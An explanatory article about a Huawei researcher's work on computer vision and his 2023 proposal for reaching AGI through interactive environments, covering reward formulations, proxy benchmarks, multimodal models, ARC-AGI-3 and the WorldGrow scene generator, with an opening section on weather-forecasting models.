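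Researchers still use Pangu-Weather as a benchmark, especially in a dispute about extreme weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes a study in which the physical model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi. The study concluded that AI systems have a built-in difficulty with conditions absent from their training data.

Biegert and colleagues tested Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer system, Aurora, on weather from 2022, and found that whether they beat the physical model depended on how the forecasts were scored. The physical model tended to do better on scores that counted only the occasions when a record occurred, and so ignored false alarms. The AI systems generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. They predicted too few extremes and lost points mostly for misses, while the physical model lost them for false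 alarms.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) finds that AI systems designed to give probabilities beat ECMWF's physical forecasts, even for record heat. This counts against the idea that AI can't predict unprecedented weather. The finding doesn't apply to Pangu-Weather, which produces a single forecast from each starting point and remains prone to missing extremes.

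## What has he argued about artificial general intelligence?

In a June 2023 paper, Xie and six Huawei colleagues argued that computer vision had fallen behind language models because it lacked an environment to learn in. They proposed building large interactive worlds and training an agent, a program that observes and acts, inside them. They gave no date for AGI. AI systems have since become much better at seeing and acting, but mostly because developers added vision to language models. The paper's emphasis on interaction has therefore held up better than its specific plan.

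### Before the AGI paper

Five of the seven authors had already written an opinion paper on what computer vision lacked, *What Is Considered Complete for Visual Recognition?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The paper calls a vision program complete if it recognises everything a person could recognise in a picture. Labelled image datasets fall far short of this. They may outline a cyclist as a "person" but not label his arms, his clothes or the cracks in the road.

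They argue that more labelling won't close the gap, because there is no end to the things one could name, and finer labels are less reliable. It is harder to say where a hand becomes a wrist than where a person ends and the sky begins. Finer labels also take longer to make. Drawing a box around an object takes two to five seconds, while tracing its outline often takes over a minute.

They proposed learning by compression instead. One network reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, and a second network rebuilds the picture from that list. In their example, a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. The first network reduces these to 15,360, or to 3,072 at the strictest setting, a 64-fold compression. The networks can rebuild a picture from so few numbers only if they have learned patterns that many pictures share, whether or not anyone has named those patterns.

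The hard part is judging the rebuilt picture. If a zebra stands on grass, damage to its stripes matters far more than damage to the grass, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison treats the two alike. Xie and colleagues suggested using existing labels, or people, to identify the important parts, but said they knew of no standard for deciding what was important. They ran no experiments to test the idea.

The system proposed in 2021 learns by compressing images and does not act on the world. In 2023, Xie and his co-authors still thought that relying on labels would not lead to further progress, but they now proposed that systems learn by acting in environments.

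### AGI as a total of rewards

The AGI paper borrows its formal goal from reinforcement learning. At each step t, an agent observes a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, and a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) measures how good that action was. The goal is a policy, a rule a = π(s) for choosing actions, that makes the total reward over an episode of T steps as large as possible:

R = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), for t = 1 to T

Image labelling is the special case T = 1, because the episode ends as soon as the program labels the picture. The label has no effect on which picture comes next. If a correct label earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average of R over many pictures is the program's accuracy.

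Xie and colleagues contrast this with the instruction "Buy me a cup of coffee". An agent has to find a shop, order, pay and carry the cup back, and each action changes what it sees next. If the errand takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and no mistake can be undone, the whole errand succeeds only about 37% of the time. A good agent can improve on that with skills that a labelling test doesn't measure, such as noticing a wrong turn and going back, or walking closer to a sign it can't read.

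The formula applies equally to a chess program and an AGI, so the generality has to come from the range of tasks that one policy can handle. It also doesn't specify where the rewards come from. It is easy to check that a coffee has arrived, but much harder to score how politely, cheaply and safely the agent bought it.

### Why language got ahead

Xie and colleagues wanted a more concrete explanation for the lag than pictures being more complex than text, and they found it in how people use GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. A chat is an environment in the sense of the formula: the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the reward is how well the reply serves the user. People can pose almost any language task in a chat, from translation to programming. Vision has no such common setting. Each task has its own collections of pictures and its own form of answer,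 such as a label, a box or an outline.

GPT did most of its learning before it chatted with anyone, which seriously weakens the paper's claim that it learned by interacting with a world of text. In pre-training, a language model predicts the next word of an existing text, and a wrong guess doesn't change what follows. By the paper's own definition, this is a long series of one-step tasks, much like labelling pictures. The seven authors concede that the pre-training text is fixed.

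A more modest version of the claim still holds. Written text records both what people were responding to and what they did, because each reply in a conversation is an action. A model that learns to predict replies therefore learns how to reply. Video mostly shows what was in front of the camera and leaves out the decisions and muscle movements of the person holding it. A model can learn what a kitchen looks like from video without learning how to move its own hand to the kettle.

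A model can still learn a lot from fixed visual data. *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, a 2024 conference paper, describes a single model trained without any language. The method turns photographs, video and labelled images into one kind of sequence, 420 billion small units in all, and trains the model to predict the next unit. A user sets the model a task by showing it a suitable series of pictures. The approach improved with larger models and more varied data, as language models do. This counts against the idea that vision needs an environment before one model can handle many tasks, though it doesn't show that such a model could run an errand.

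### Proxy tasks

Xie uses "proxy task" to mean a fixed test that stands in for acting in the world. Under the heading "Proxy is Dying", he and his colleagues argue that pursuing higher accuracy on such tests can now lead researchers away from AGI.

The 2021 paper points out that a strict segmentation test requires exact borders, even though many pixels on a border don't clearly belong to either side. A program that gains the last few points may therefore be learning the habits of the people who drew the outlines. Xie had himself co-written many papers that report gains of a few points or less on standard benchmarks.

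Vincent Sitzmann goes further, arguing that computer vision as we know it may become obsolete, with what remains absorbed into systems that learn perception and action together. In reply, Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) questions whether action is the only purpose of vision. Xie's own career supports that reply. A doctor checking a CT scan for a tumour needs a correct answer, which a program can give in one step. Pangu-Weather also forecasts the weather without acting on it. For such uses, the fixed test is close to the real job, and better accuracy is worth having whether or not it leads to AGI.

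Simulated worlds would still be proxies if they replaced labelled pictures. A score in a simulated kitchen stands in for performance in real kitchens, and an agent can learn the quirks of a simulator just as a classifier can learn the quirks of a dataset. But the simulated kitchen is a better proxy for errands than labelled pictures are, because the agent's actions affect what it has to deal with next.

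### The three-stage plan

The first stage of the plan is to build large, realistic environments that an agent can interact with. Training an agent from scratch in the real world would be slow and could be dangerous, so it makes sense to start in simulation. Language models could be trained on text that people had already written for their own reasons, but nobody had built a simulated town full of objects that an agent can pick up, open and break.

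In the second stage, the agent moves around and learns to predict the frames it will see after each action. This is the visual counterpart of predicting the next word, and it needs no human labels because the actual next frames serve as the answers.

But predicting frames brings back the zebra problem, because a training method has to decide which errors in a predicted frame matter, and most of a frame is usually irrelevant to the task. A network that predicts frames may also blur different possible futures together, as Pangu-Weather does with storms. In principle, rewards could determine which details matter, because a detail is important if it changes what the agent should do. But in this plan, the agent learns to predict frames before it has any tasks to be rewarded for.

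The third stage trains the agent to carry out instructions, much as developers turn a language model that predicts text into an assistant that answers requests. Somebody must then define success for each kind of instruction, which is difficult for anything less specific than, for example, a request for coffee. Xie and colleagues present the whole pipeline as a vision to work towards and had not built it.

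Some newer systems combine the first two stages in the opposite order. Their developers train a network to generate the next frames of a video, then use it as the environment. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) presents one of these, LingBot-World, which responds to actions and keeps a scene consistent over long stretches. Its developers converted the generated video into three-dimensional maps of points that fit together across frames, although they had not programmed in this consistency. They call the maps a promising source of training data for future agents with bodies. The result supports Xie and his co-authors on one point, that predicting frames teaches a network something about the layout of a scene. It also suggests that much of an environment can be learned from recordings instead of built by hand.

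### Was a separate route necessary?

The main alternative to the plan is to connect a vision network to a language model and train them together. *From Multi-Modal Pre-Training to Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a 2024 Fudan University survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes such multimodal models as a practical approach to AGI because they can perceive, interact and reason across many situations. The language model provides the common setting that vision lacked. A user can ask about a picture in words and get back a label, a description or a plan.

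Xie has worked on this approach himself. The dblp bibliography lists several of his papers on multimodal models since 2023, including one from January 2024 on repairing their "information loss" by adding specialised vision networks. A model that turns a picture into a limited set of inputs for a language model can lose details the user asks about later. His work on improving these models suggests that he didn't regard environments as the only way forward.

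Computer vision may still lag behind language models. In *Training the AIs' Eyes*, an undated interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Joseph Nelson says it trails them in understanding the real world, in speed and in practical use. Nelson runs Roboflow, which sells vision tools, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of the argument because it is interactive. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal of small game-like worlds, made of coloured squares, by acting in them. If a general-purpose model built on a language model does well there, that is strong evidence that an AI system can become good at unfamiliar interactive tasks without the three-stage plan.

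A good score on grids of coloured squares is weaker evidence about vision, because such a grid is much easier to write down as text than a crowded café. A model that masters the grids may still fail at a task in the café, such as carrying coffee without spilling it.

Success on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with the broader claim that AI needs to learn by acting, because developers now train their leading models partly by reinforcement learning. Much of that training uses text and code, where success is easy to check. Xie and his co-authors seem to have been right about the value of interaction, but too quick to assume that vision would need its own development path modeled on GPT's.

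### WorldGrow

Xie has since co-written *WorldGrow* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a problem very close to the first stage. It describes a way to generate three-dimensional indoor scenes that can keep growing without a fixed limit. It describes endless worlds as "foundational" for embodied AI (agents with real or simulated bodies), because agents could explore and plan without reaching the edge of the map.

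WorldGrow builds a scene block by block. The researchers cut 3,425 furnished virtual houses into about 120,000 small blocks and 38,000 larger ones with four times the floor area. During training they hid three quarters of a block and had the network fill it in from the remaining quarter, so it learned to continue a room from one corner.

The program makes a new scene by generating one block and then adding others that overlap their neighbours, so walls and furniture continue across the joins. A first pass with large blocks sets out the rough layout, a second network adds finer shapes, and a third adds colours and textures. Large blocks help the program place rooms sensibly but can't hold much detail, so it also uses smaller ones. The networks build on TRELLIS, an existing model for generating single objects.

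WorldGrow generates one block in 20 seconds on a single GPU, and a scene of 10 × 10 blocks, about 272 m², in half an hour. In a study with 91 participants, its unbounded scenes scored 4.69 out of 5 for continuity, compared with 3.36 for the next best method, BlockFusion. Quality also did not drop as the scenes grew. On a measure of how far generated blocks differ from real ones, where lower is better, WorldGrow scored 7.52 in small scenes and 5.43 in the outer parts of larger ones, while the score of a rival method, SynCity, worsened from 34.69 to 51.97.

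This is good progress on size, but the coffee errand also requires an agent to handle objects. Li and colleagues describe the spaces as "walk-only". An agent can find its way through the rooms, which is useful for testing navigation, but it can't open drawers or lift cups. The scenes extend only horizontally, so they have no upper floors, and users can't yet ask for a particular kind of room. The training houses also limit how varied the scenes can be. The researchers tried city streets as well, but describe those experiments as preliminary.

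WorldGrow is probably connected to the 2023 plan, since its stated purpose fits the first stage well and Xie and Tian are authors of both papers. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues don't present WorldGrow as a stage of that pipeline, and they also mention video games, film and computer-aided design. Xie is the seventh of nine authors, and the lead author did the work as an intern at Huawei. Xie had also co-written papers on three-dimensional scenes by 2022, before the AGI paper.

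*Code World Model* (2026), a paper by other researchers on AI coding agents that build worlds, cites WorldGrow alongside work on writing ARC-AGI-3 environments as runnable programs. Unlike a generated room without moving parts, a program can specify exactly what happens when someone opens a drawer.

Xie kept working on proxy tasks after 2023. According to dblp, he continued to co-write papers on segmentation and object detection, including new preprints in 2024 and 2025. Most have a younger first author, and students still need results that reviewers can compare. Even so, the papers show that "Proxy is Dying" was a view about where the field should go, and that he didn't apply it as a rule to his own work.

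### Language models, safety and Zhihu

Xie and colleagues call chat systems a promising direction for AGI in language, but complain that vision has not kept up. Three months later, Xie co-authored QA-LoRA, the method for adapting compressed language models. Nothing in these papers suggests that he is sceptical about language models or near-term AGI.

His views on AI safety and governance are undocumented. The AGI paper discusses safety only as a practical hazard of letting agents act in the real world, and none of his paper titles listed on dblp from 2023 to 2025 is about safety or governance. The paper's formula raises a safety question, because an agent that maximises a reward for delivering coffee has no reason to avoid harm that the reward doesn't penalise.

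Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that Chinese AI laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones were reporting, and should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). There is no evidence of whether Xie agrees.

No reliable source documents what Xie has written on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, how many people read it, or how he might have become prominent there. An answer on Zhihu can be a full essay. For example, a long article about OpenAI's o3 model on the website 01.me first appeared as a Zhihu answer.
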